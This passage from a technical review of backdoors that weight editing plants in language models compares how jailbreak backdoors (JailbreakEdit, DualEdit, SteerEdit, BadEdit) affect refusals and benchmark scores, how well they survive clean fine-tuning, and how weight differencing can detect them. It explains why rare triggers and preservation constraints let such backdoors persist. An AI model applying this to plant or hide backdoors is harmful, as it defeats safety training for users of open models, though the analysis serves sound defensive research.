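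The edit may not have caused the drop. Five very different editing methods all brought LLaMA-3.1-8B to between 20% and 24% on DAN, which would be surprising if each had disturbed the model in its own way. The edited and unedited models may have answered different samples of prompts, which could explain some or all of the drop. The DualEdit rates on DAN correspond to whole numbers out of 176 prompts (155 successes with the trigger and 36 without), although the full collection has 390. The unedited model's rates fit neither total.

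Yin and colleagues re-ran DualEdit and did not find the same drop. It left Qwen2.5-7B's untriggered compliance on DAN almost unchanged, at 41.5% against 41.3%. On LLaMA-2-7B, untriggered compliance rose by 7.5 to 10 points on all three of these collections, so the two papers' results differ even in the direction of the side effect.

In other cases, the edit clearly increased compliance with harmful requests even without the trigger. Chen and colleagues report that this untriggered compliance stayed within five percentage points of the clean model's on most of their models. The exception was Vicuna-7B, where it rose from 33.56% to 49.66% on one collection of requests. In the DualEdit paper's tests of LLaMA-3.2-3B, JailbreakEdit raised untriggered compliance on Misuse from 13.06% to 41.90%, while DualEdit left it at 12.67%.

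SteerEdit uses a null-space projection to keep the edit inactive on ordinary inputs. Without this constraint, Llama-3-8B's untriggered compliance with StrongREJECT prompts rose from 2.3% to 63.7%, close to the 65.5% success rate with the trigger. The model had become generally compliant, and the trigger made little difference. Using an everyday word as the trigger raised untriggered compliance to 61.3% even with the constraint in place, which is consistent with the disturbance formula's prediction for common words.

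Together, the constraint and a rare trigger separate triggered from untriggered behavior well, but not perfectly. Without the trigger, Llama-3-8B's compliance on DNA still rose from 17.8% to 25.4%, perhaps because the projection covers only a sample of keys.

An edit meant to turn off refusals can also make a model refuse more harmless questions. Yin and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Unedited Llama-3-8B refused 4.0% of them. It refused 22.8% after JailbreakEdit, 4.4% after DualEdit and 1.2% after SteerEdit. Success rates and counts of harmful answers given without the trigger don't measure this effect.

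Yang and colleagues mention that, as a side effect, their edited models became more vulnerable to direct prompt attacks, which use the wording of a prompt to get past a model's refusals. If this also holds when the trigger is absent, the edit has weakened the trained refusal in general, as well as adding an exception for the trigger.

### DualEdit's benchmark scores

Jiang and colleagues also compared each model before and after the edit on seven tests of general ability. MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects. QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. ARC has an easy and a harder set of science questions.

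| Benchmark | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.13 → 53.89 (−0.24) | 72.95 → 71.81 (−1.14) | 76.47 → 73.45 (−3.02) |
| SST-2 | 86.35 → 88.41 (+2.06) | 90.94 → 86.47 (−4.47) | 84.29 → 85.44 (+1.15) |
| QNLI | 52.20 → 51.83 (−0.37) | 72.90 → 66.90 (−6.00) | 72.87 → 69.77 (−3.10) |
| BoolQ | 78.33 → 78.36 (+0.03) | 83.76 → 83.23 (−0.53) | 85.53 → 83.23 (−2.30) |
| GSM8K | 20.39 → 22.44 (+2.05) | 74.37 → 73.01 (−1.36) | 84.76 → 80.09 (−4.67) |
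| ARC-Easy | 74.53 → 74.49 (−0.04) | 93.35 → 92.97 (−0.38) | 96.88 → 95.24 (−1.64) |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.02 → 57.67 (−0.35) | 83.19 → 83.62 (+0.43) | 90.67 → 83.53 (−7.14) |
| Average | 60.56 → 61.01 (+0.45) | 81.64 → 79.72 (−1.92) | 84.50 → 81.54 (−2.96) |

The paper summarises this as an average drop below 1.48%. That figure is the mean of changes of +0.45, −1.92 and −2.96 points, so the weakest model's gain partly offsets the losses on the other two, which average 2.44 points.

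The gain comes from SST-2 and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, LLaMA-2-7B's scores fell by an average of 0.2 points. Its scores on some benchmarks also had little room to fall, since its 52% on QNLI was close to guessing and it solved only a fifth of the arithmetic problems.

The largest loss, 7.14 points on ARC-Challenge for Qwen2.5-7B, is hard to dismiss as noise. The usual test set has 1,172 questions, so the loss would be about 84 correct answers. The share of wrong answers rose from 9.3% to 16.5%, an increase of more than three-quarters. That is a substantial loss for one rank-one edit that is meant to stay inactive without its trigger, and it is barely visible in an average over seven tests and three models.

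Three models are too few to establish that stronger models lose more, though the averages might suggest that they do, perhaps because their abilities are easier to disturb. If ability had no influence, the losses would still fall in this order one time in six. LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2.5 also have nearly the same average before the edit, so the comparison is between one weak model and two strong ones, and the weak one is also the oldest.

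The edit may also suit LLaMA-2 best because Jiang and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B as the reference for their settings and carried these over to the other models almost unchanged. They report one result per model without a margin of error, so chance could also explain some of the differences between models. The losses occur on different benchmarks too. On LLaMA-3.1, SST-2 and QNLI account for more than three-quarters of the net loss, while on Qwen2.5, the SST-2 score rose and the ARC-Challenge score fell most.

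Later scores from Yin and colleagues don't support a simple trend either. They measured how much of its score a model keeps on average over three benchmarks. After DualEdit, Qwen2.5-7B again kept the least (86.2%), while LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both kept 95.7%. After ROME, Qwen2.5-7B kept the most (97.7%) and Llama-3-8B the least (85.9%).

ROME scored well on Qwen2.5-7B because its backdoor hardly worked there, raising success on StrongREJECT only from 5.9% to 9.9%. Limited damage to the model means little unless the edit actually stored the policy.

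### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

Chen and colleagues tested general ability only with MMLU, and their edit seems to do little harm by that measure. Without the trigger, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 43.0% to 43.9% after the edit, and the scores of the three other models they tested changed by at most 0.7 points. Even with the trigger attached to the questions, no score fell by more than 1.7 points, so activating the backdoor didn't stop the models from answering multiple-choice questions.

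MMLU scores don't carry over between papers, incidentally. Jiang and colleagues measured 54.13% for the unedited LLaMA-2-7B chat model, 11 points more.

The results differ when the model has to write. AlpacaEval gives a model various ordinary instructions, and a strong language model judges whether its answers are better than a reference model's. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length. Yin and colleagues combined AlpacaEval with GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

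| Model and benchmark | Unedited | ROME | JailbreakEdit | DualEdit | SteerEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 14.0 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 47.6 | 47.2 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 21.1 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 33.2 | 25.0 | 10.5 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 52.2 | 49.3 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
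| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.6 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 32.6 | 32.2 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 62.4 | 62.3 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 84.8 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

JailbreakEdit reduced each model's AlpacaEval score by about two-thirds, although LLaMA-2-7B's MMLU score rose slightly in the method's original tests. DualEdit similarly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score by 39% without lowering its TruthfulQA score. An edited model needs only one correct token to pick from four options, but it has hundreds of chances to go wrong in a written answer.

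These are re-runs by the developers of a competing method, who had a strong incentive to tune their own edit more carefully than the others. Small differences between papers also deserve little weight. For example, DualEdit raised LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K score by 2.05 points in its own paper and lowered it by 1.8 in this one. However, a loss of two-thirds on three different models is too large for that kind of variation, and the re-runs would need serious errors to produce it.

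SteerEdit did best overall, keeping an average of between 97.0% and 98.6% of the three scores. Without the null-space constraint, it kept only 61.2% on Llama-3-8B. The content of the policy was the same in both versions, so most of the damage came from the policy affecting inputs it wasn't meant for. Even with the constraint, strengthening the edit raised its success rate but eventually lowered utility, most noticeably on AlpacaEval.

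None of the JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit papers reports a standard measure of fluency, such as perplexity or n-gram entropy, and the DualEdit paper has no substitute for one. AlpacaEval comes closest, because a judge would presumably mark down clumsy or repetitive prose, but the score also reflects accuracy and helpfulness. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim stronger attacks than earlier edits but give no figures for utility or fluency.

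Chen and colleagues counted sentences as a rough guide to the quality of triggered answers. After the stronger version of JailbreakEdit, 93.1% of answers had more than eight sentences, compared with 75.0% after the adapted ROME edit. They chose this measure to show that a rival method nearly always gave one-sentence answers. It does that well, but a model that repeated itself in a loop would also score highly.

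## What ordinary knowledge editing does to general ability and fluency

Most of the people who measured how much an edited backdoor degrades a model had also invented the backdoor, and they presented low degradation as one of its advantages. Researchers who study factual editing have no attack to promote. They treat ROME, MEMIT and their successors as ways to correct a model's knowledge, and several groups have looked for the damage these methods cause.

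Results from studies of ordinary knowledge editing transfer to backdoors because both apply the same update to the same matrices. These studies also cover far more edits. An accident that happens once in 300 edits probably won't occur when someone installs a handful of backdoors, but it will occur dozens of times when someone edits a whole dataset of facts.

Ordinary knowledge editing becomes a weaker comparison for backdoors as edits accumulate, because a backdoor needs only one condition rather than the thousands of associations in a knowledge base. BadEdit wrote at most 30 keys per layer, and DualEdit wrote one. Results for one edit and for a few dozen are therefore the most relevant, and results for thousands mainly show how damage builds up. A backdoor may also have to override a trained refusal, which could take a larger residual than a typical factual edit that swaps one city or employer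 for another.

### Single edits that destroy the model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ROME, MEMIT and two other methods on three models, applying each edit separately to the original model. After each edit they measured perplexity on 50 English sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused collapses in all three models when the facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 facts.

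| Model | Facts that caused collapse | Share of CounterFact | Perplexity before | Perplexity after the worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 0.35% | 68.4 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.39% | 50.3 | 184,391 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21 | 0.10% | 37.3 | 7,751 |

The worst edit cut GPT-J's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 61.4% to zero. The edited model also did little better than chance on two multiple-choice tests. Such collapses are so rare that they barely change average scores, which may be why earlier work missed them.

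Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to ROME's published code. The derivation uses a single key $k$, averaged over versions of the prompt with different text in front. The code used that average in some places and the key of the bare prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k_o}$$

The correct denominator, $k^{T}C^{-1}k$, is always positive, but a denominator computed from two different keys can be close to zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, replacing the second $(1,1)$ with $(1,0)$ would reduce the denominator from 1.01 to 0.01, making every entry of the update 101 times as large for the same residual.

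The formula also explains why testing the edited fact doesn't reveal the damage. For the bare key $k_o$, the denominator cancels and the edited layer returns exactly $v_*$, so the model gives the new answer. For most other keys the denominator doesn't cancel, and dividing by almost zero produces an enormous shift. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli) had already reported that ROME successfully stores the facts whose edits disable the model.

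In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the facts that cause collapse have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key in these models differs from the keys of later tokens, perhaps partly because the first token has no earlier text to draw on. Adding text before the subject means it is no longer the first token, so its key with the added text is far from its key without it. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the facts that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary ones.

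LLaMA-2 mostly avoids the problem because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every input. When Yang, Sun and colleagues removed the marker, the model collapsed in the same way. The 21 collapses that occurred with the marker in place involve subjects that end in a full stop, and nobody has explained them.

The repair is to use one kind of key throughout. With the averaged key, the highest perplexity among the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But when prompts were written as people would normally type them, the model gave the new answer for only 5% of these facts in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in LLaMA-2, because the bare prompt no longer produced the stored key. When Yang, Sun and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91%.

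A software fault causes these collapses, so they are weak evidence of how much storing an association harms a model. Inserting a backdoor with the unrepaired code could still trigger the fault.

### The cost of an ordinary edit

The same experiments included 1,000 facts that had not caused a collapse. The table gives the highest perplexity from any one of these edits.

| Model | Unedited | Worst ordinary edit, original ROME | Worst ordinary edit, repaired ROME |
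|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 74.32 (+8.1%) | 70.28 (+2.2%) |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 50.77 (+3.5%) | 50.57 (+3.1%) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 33.18 | 36.68 (+10.5%) | 33.55 (+1.1%) |

These are the worst cases, so a typical edit raises perplexity less. But fifty sentences are a small sample, and Sutton and colleagues found an average rise of 6.8% for GPT-J, which is higher than the worst case here. They edited a later layer and measured perplexity on different text, so the effect of a single edit seems to depend on the layer and the text.

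The repair also seems to reduce spillover in GPT-J. Before editing, the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one on about 83% of CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli report that across 5,000 separate edits, this share averaged 75.8% with the original code and 80.6% with the repaired version. In GPT-2 XL, the repair raised the average only from 75.8% to 76.4%.

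The change in the weights looks drastic compared with these losses. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, averaged 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and found that a tenth of the entries in the edited matrix changed by more than 17%. Some of those percentages are large only because the original weight was close to zero. ROME's weighting by $C$ also lets it change a matrix a lot without changing the layer's usual output much. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to the damage from a single edit.

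### Dozens of edits

Gu, Xu and colleagues then made edits one after another and tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and dialogue. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. The total absolute change in the edited matrix of GPT-2 XL rose about sevenfold, from 9,079 after one edit to 63,248 after fifteen. One would expect roughly a fourfold increase (the square root of 15) if the updates had pointed in unrelated directions, and a fifteenfold increase if they had all pointed the same way. Successive edits therefore seem to partly reinforce one another, although one unusually large edit could also have raised the total.

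RECT, a method for limiting the damage editing does to general ability, keeps only the 40% of entries in the update with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. It preserved more than 94% of the editing performance and reduced the damage on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

Yang, Sun and colleagues published scores for LLaMA-2-7B after 107 successive edits with facts that had not caused a collapse. The model chooses between given answers in PIQA, HellaSwag and the four MMLU subjects they used, and produces its own answers in the last three tests.

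| Test | Unedited | After 107 ROME edits | After 107 MEMIT edits | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 78.5 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 57.1 | 56.6 | 47.5 | 25 |
| MMLU, four subjects | 36.9 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 25 |
| LAMBADA | 68.1 | 67.3 | 49.2 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 18.6 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0 |

Yang, Sun and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT preserve the model's abilities when editing ordinary facts. This is roughly right for ROME, which lowered the model's scores by about 7% on Natural Questions and SQuAD and by less than 1% on the three multiple-choice tests. It is hard to accept for MEMIT, which raised perplexity from 37 to 100 and lowered the model's score by 94% on Natural Questions, though by only 10% on PIQA. Similarly, JailbreakEdit left the MMLU score stable but greatly reduced the quality of written answers.

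MEMIT's poor result is surprising, because it usually withstands long sequences of edits better than ROME. The result comes from a single run on one model, and the test applied MEMIT one fact at a time, although its main advantage is writing many facts together. BadEdit also applies MEMIT's formula several times in succession, but only to a few small batches.

When the edits used the 107 facts that had each made a model collapse after a single edit, nearly every method made every model collapse within 60 edits. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL almost intact, with a perplexity of 72.9, but stored only 23 of the 107 facts. Similarly, the ROME backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B did the model no harm but hardly worked.

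### Thousands of edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described two phases of decline in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at general tasks. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 ROME edits, a single edit wiped out almost everything, including the ability to accept new edits. That edit did the same damage when they made it on an unedited model.

The fault in the code probably explains most of this second phase. If 0.39% of facts break GPT-J, a random sequence of 100 edits has a 32% chance of including at least one of them, and a sequence of 1,000 has a 98% chance. The models failed in about that range. With MEMIT, however, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits, and the edit that finally broke it did no such harm when it came first, so the damage must have accumulated.

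Studies using CounterFact report the same two measures, so their methods can be compared on GPT-J. The first is the share of edited facts for which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The second is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which it still assigns the old answer a higher probability. A model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score around 50% on both.

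| Method | Edits | New answer preferred | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| Repaired ROME | 1 | 99.7 | 80.6 |
| Original ROME | 2,000 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.8 | 75.5 |
| Original ROME | 5,000 | 62.4 | 52.1 |
| Repaired ROME | 5,000 | 97.9 | 59.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

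The figures for 2,000 edits come from Fang and colleagues, who applied MEMIT and AlphaEdit in batches of 100. The figures for repaired ROME, and for the original ROME after 5,000 edits, come from Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli. Their repair raised their combined score after 5,000 edits from 57.5 to 80.2, but most of the gain came from storing the new facts. The model had still lost most of what it knew about similar subjects, and they acknowledge that general performance keeps declining at this scale.

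The last two rows come from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, in which Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, all four of their models scored close to 50% on both measures. By 10,000, GPT-J appeared to have recovered almost completely. Further editing seems unlikely to restore thousands of lost facts, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The drop at 5,000 edits could equally be an artefact.

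LLaMA3-8B's scores on general benchmarks held up until about 5,000 edits and then declined. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on a reading test from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones also deteriorated sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits were related to refusals.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit damaged some models without reliably storing the new facts. After 2,000 edits to Gemma-2-2B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 45% of cases, while the share of old answers kept for similar subjects fell from 86% to 55%. Gemma-2 rescales the output of its MLP layers before adding it to the residual stream, and they suspect that this makes AlphaEdit's calculation of the edit inaccurate. After the same number of edits to Qwen2.5-3B, the success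 rate was 99.8%, and the share of old answers kept for similar subjects fell by only four points. Low damage in one model family is therefore weak evidence that damage will be low in another.

### Why the edited matrix keeps growing

The edited matrix moves further from its original values with every edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli argue that a model's layers have learned to work together, and that a layer that drifts too far becomes incompatible with the rest. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found more specifically that the norm of the matrix, a measure of the overall size of its entries, grows out of proportion to that of other layers. Larger entries give the layer a larger output and more influence over the answer, which they call "importance hacking".

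The structure of the transformer makes this plausible. Later layers normalise the residual stream before they use it. If one layer's contribution becomes ten times as long, it dominates the sum, and normalising shrinks the contributions of the other layers. An editor that keeps searching for values that make the new answer very likely can therefore succeed by outweighing the other layers. The enlarged matrix can also outweigh them on inputs unrelated to the edited facts.

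Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues stop the search for values earlier and limit the growth of the norm, and report 10,000 successive edits without a loss on general tasks. A single backdoor doesn't accumulate changes the way successive edits do, but an attacker can also make a value work by making it large, which the disturbance formula predicts will damage the model.

### Repetitive text and high perplexity

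One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL barely changed n-gram entropy in Meng and colleagues' original tests. After 2,000 edits, Fang and colleagues measured the following values:

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 626.6 | 366.1 | 477.3 | 597.9 |
| GPT-J | 621.8 | 589.4 | 546.3 | 618.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 635.2 | 449.1 | 437.4 | 622.5 |

Editing GPT-J with ROME reduced the entropy of its text by only 5%, but in the same experiment the text's similarity to reference texts dropped from 29.7 to 3.2. The model was presumably still producing varied words that no longer had much to do with the subject, which entropy doesn't detect because it only measures how repetitive the text is.

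Yang, Sun and colleagues give a clearer example from two single edits to GPT-2 XL. One left the model intact, with a perplexity of 68.4, 70.8% on PIQA and an entropy of 642.7. The other broke it, raising perplexity to 6,275 and reducing PIQA to 54.6%, but entropy fell only to 612.3. The standard check for changes to unrelated answers ranked the two models in the wrong order, giving the broken model a perfect score and the intact one zero.

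They therefore proposed perplexity as a quick test for collapse. To check it, they created 23 damaged versions of each of three models, with perplexities from near the original value to about 50,000, and found that task scores fell as perplexity rose. They recommend the measure for spotting drastic changes, not for fine comparisons. Most of the versions they tested were badly damaged, whereas a typical backdoored model would have a perplexity near the original value, where small differences are much less informative.

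AlphaEdit's scores for storing facts have held up in an independent test, but its claim to preserve fluent writing has not. When Suresh and Hariharan ran the published code, the text-generation function produced incoherent output even for unedited models, apparently because it mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing the function seemed to fix the unedited models, but text from the edited ones remained incoherent. They couldn't determine whether editing or a remaining bug was responsible.

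### Tests that overstate success

An edit can also look better than it is because the test is too easy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual tests with more realistic ones. For a LLaMA-2-7B chat model, the share of edited questions that the model answered correctly was:

| Dataset | ROME, usual test | ROME, realistic test | MEMIT, usual test | MEMIT, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
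| ZsRE | 96.4 | 74.1 | 95.0 | 68.5 |
| CounterFact | 99.6 | 83.6 | 99.7 | 79.7 |
| QAEdit | 95.5 | 58.5 | 92.9 | 55.2 |

Each edit started from the original model, so accumulated damage can't explain the gap. Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing. To score an answer of several tokens, the tester feeds the model the correct answer up to each point and checks only the next token. This prevents an early mistake from affecting the rest of the answer, as it would if the model were writing by itself. The CounterFact tests are also lenient, because the model passes if it assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write neither.

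Whether an edit works also depends on the form of the prompt. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited facts in the form of a question, then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same fact. About 70% of the successful edits failed this test. Most edits had changed how the model responded to a particular question but didn't carry over to its ordinary writing.

Backdoor experiments are less exposed to teacher forcing. Teacher forcing makes no difference when the output is a one-word label, and MEGen, JailbreakEdit and DualEdit were evaluated on text that the models had written themselves. But the results of backdoor experiments still depend on form. BadEdit's success rate fell by up to 42 points when the prompt asked for a different label word, much as the question-and-answer edits failed in sentences. Similarly, where JailbreakEdit produced agreeable openings without real compliance,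 it succeeded only on the part of the output that the edit directly targets.

The leniency is probably a bigger problem when measuring damage, because multiple-choice tests are lenient in the same way. If so, this kind of testing makes edits look more successful and less harmful than they are.

### What has replaced the results of 2024

ROME's sudden collapses are now mostly of historical interest, since the cause is known and the repair is simple. Newer editors also perform better over long sequences of edits than MEMIT and ROME, which fail rapidly. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports stable results on LLaMA-3-8B for up to 15,000 facts, while the older methods declined progressively. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) extends sequences to 500,000 edits on one dataset and two million on another. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes facts to a conditional memory, and the model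 still recalls them well, in varied phrasings, after 5,000 edits.

These are developers' results for their own methods, and accuracy on the edited facts does not show that general ability is undamaged. AlphaEdit looked stable up to 3,000 edits in its developers' tests and declined only when someone else tested it with more. The type of content also matters. In *EvoEdit* (2025), where the new knowledge is free text, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit deteriorated substantially within 500 edits.

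A single factual edit usually raises perplexity by a few per cent at most, with some spillover onto similar subjects. A hundred edits can do almost no harm, as with ROME on LLaMA-2, or remove most of the model's ability to answer open questions, as with MEMIT on the same model. Several thousand edits with the older methods ruin the model, and with AlphaEdit they make it lose a noticeable part of its knowledge of neighbouring facts. The newest methods may do better.

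Some backdoors reduce general ability surprisingly more than ordinary knowledge edits do. DualEdit's single rank-one edit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark average by about three points, whereas 107 ROME edits lowered each of LLaMA-2-7B's scores by less than 1.5 points. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, the damage depends less on the number of associations edited than on what each one has to override, and replacing one city with another would be a much smaller change than making the model comply with a request it would have refused.

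## How long edited backdoors last and whether they can be found

An edited backdoor can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged, but it is still a poor way to store a hidden policy if later training erases it or anyone who inspects the weights can see it. People who download an open-weight model often train it further on their own data, and they may have the original version to compare it with.

### Training on clean data

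Li and colleagues trained their backdoored models on clean data to see whether the backdoors would survive. For the two classification tasks, they updated all the weights in three passes over the target task's full training set. For the CounterFact and ConvSent backdoors, they used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training for BadEdit and for Logit Anchoring, the fine-tuning attack that generally held up best.

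| Model and task | BadEdit | Logit Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 100 → 100 | 54.68 → 29.26 |
| GPT2-XL, AGNews | 99.95 → 99.91 | 84.84 → 34.71 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 99.84 → 99.92 | 91.57 → 50.60 |
| GPT2-XL, ConvSent | 96.40 → 82.50 | 88.54 → 19.29 |
| GPT-J, SST-2 | 100 → 89.34 | 90.13 → 43.71 |
| GPT-J, AGNews | 100 → 85.13 | 86.88 → 17.96 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 99.97 → 99.85 | 88.46 → 37.59 |
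| GPT-J, ConvSent | 96.92 → 84.39 | 96.15 → 13.71 |

Every edited backdoor still worked on more than 80% of triggered inputs. The test is demanding for the classification tasks because the training data came from the task that the backdoor targets.

The comparison with Logit Anchoring is less informative, because that attack was trained on only 15 examples. On ConvSent, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-J also changed the sentiment of 73% to 83% of their replies to inputs without the trigger. Much of their apparent success was therefore negativity that didn't depend on the trigger, and instruction training that repaired the model would remove it. The results don't show how long a backdoor properly trained on plenty of data would last.

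Qiu and colleagues trained their MEGen models on the full SST-2 and AGNews training sets. Afterwards, the backdoors in LLaMA-2-7B succeeded on between 91.6% and 94.0% of triggered film reviews and between 94.7% and 98.2% of triggered news items. The Baichuan2 backdoor's success rate on film reviews fell from 99.8% to 96.3%. No model produced the planted content without the trigger.

These figures are similar to BadEdit's, but the test is easier for a backdoor to survive. Qiu and colleagues used QLoRA, a memory-saving training method that freezes the original weights at reduced precision and trains small additional matrices alongside them. Training therefore can't overwrite the edit and can only counteract it. The result does suggest that rounding the weights doesn't destroy the backdoor.

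### Why clean training leaves the edit alone

Li and colleagues credit the survival of their backdoors to triggers that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. The arithmetic of training supports this. Let $k_i$ be the key at position $i$ of the training text and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\sum_i g_i k_i^{T}$, so it changes the value returned for the trigger's key by

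$$-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(k_i^{T}k_*)$$

A training example therefore changes the stored value only to the extent that its key resembles the trigger's. The size of the change also depends on the gradient $g_i$. If the edit has barely changed the model's answers on clean text, it causes almost no error there for training to correct.

The two-dimensional example from the mathematics of ROME shows both effects. The edit makes the trigger key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$ instead of $(1,1)$, and ordinary text consists almost entirely of the key $(1,0)$. Suppose someone then trains the edited layer on $(1,0)$ until that key returns its original value. The edit weighted by $C$ had shifted the output for $(1,0)$ by only 0.02, so the training undoes little of it, and the trigger still returns $(1,2.98)$. The unweighted edit had shifted that output by 1, so the same training halves the planted change and the trigger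 returns $(1,2)$.

So the preservation constraint protects the backdoor too. Training on the rare key $(0,1)$ as well would remove either edit completely, so the coverage of the training data matters more than its quantity.

This explanation is incomplete because it describes only plain gradient descent on one matrix. Li and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so even small gradients can have a noticeable effect. Training also changes the layers that produce the trigger's key and the layers that read its value. Some of these factors may explain why GPT-J lost 11 and 15 percentage points on the classification tasks while GPT2-XL lost almost nothing. The trigger's rarity can't explain the difference, because both models had the same trigger by default. GPT-J also lost more despite receiving half as many training steps.

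A direct test of whether a backdoor needs a rare trigger to survive clean training would plant common and rare triggers in separate copies of the same model, then train both copies on the same clean data. The BadEdit experiments varied the trigger and the later training separately. MEGen's backdoors survived later training with ordinary words as triggers, but this is weak evidence that rarity is unnecessary because QLoRA froze the edited weights.

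Removal should be much easier if the defender knows the trigger, because training on triggered inputs with correct answers produces a large error at exactly the key that the edit uses. Finding the trigger is harder, but the defender can use the weights to help find it.

### Subtracting the original weights

Many older defences look for doctored examples in a training set. An edited backdoor has no such training set, so defenders have to examine the model itself. If they have the original model, the simplest check is to subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. After a locate-and-edit attack, the difference is zero except in a few MLP matrices, whereas full fine-tuning normally changes matrices throughout the model.

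The difference between the edited and original matrices also has low rank. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and the rank is the number of pieces. For the matrix edited in GPT-J, the difference could have as many as 4,096 pieces, but a single ROME edit produces only one and BadEdit produces at most 30. Rounding in the saved files would add many tiny pieces, so a defender would look for a sharp drop in size after the first few.

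*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the difference between the original and edited models reveals about the edit, with a focus on privacy. If a company edits a model to erase somebody's phone number, a person with both versions might use the difference to work out whose number it was. The same calculation could help a defender identify a backdoor's trigger.

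Its first step undoes the weighting by $C$. For a ROME edit, multiplying the difference by $C$ gives

$$\Delta C = \frac{r\,k_*^{T}}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

so that every row is a multiple of the key. In the two-dimensional example, the second row of the change is $(0.02, 1.98)$, which doesn't look much like the trigger's key. Multiplying it by $C = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ gives $(1.98, 1.98)$, which points in exactly the direction of $(1,1)$.

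For a MEMIT batch with keys $K_1$ and residuals $R$, Sun and colleagues rewrite the update so that

$$\Delta C_0 = R\,(I + K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^{T}$$

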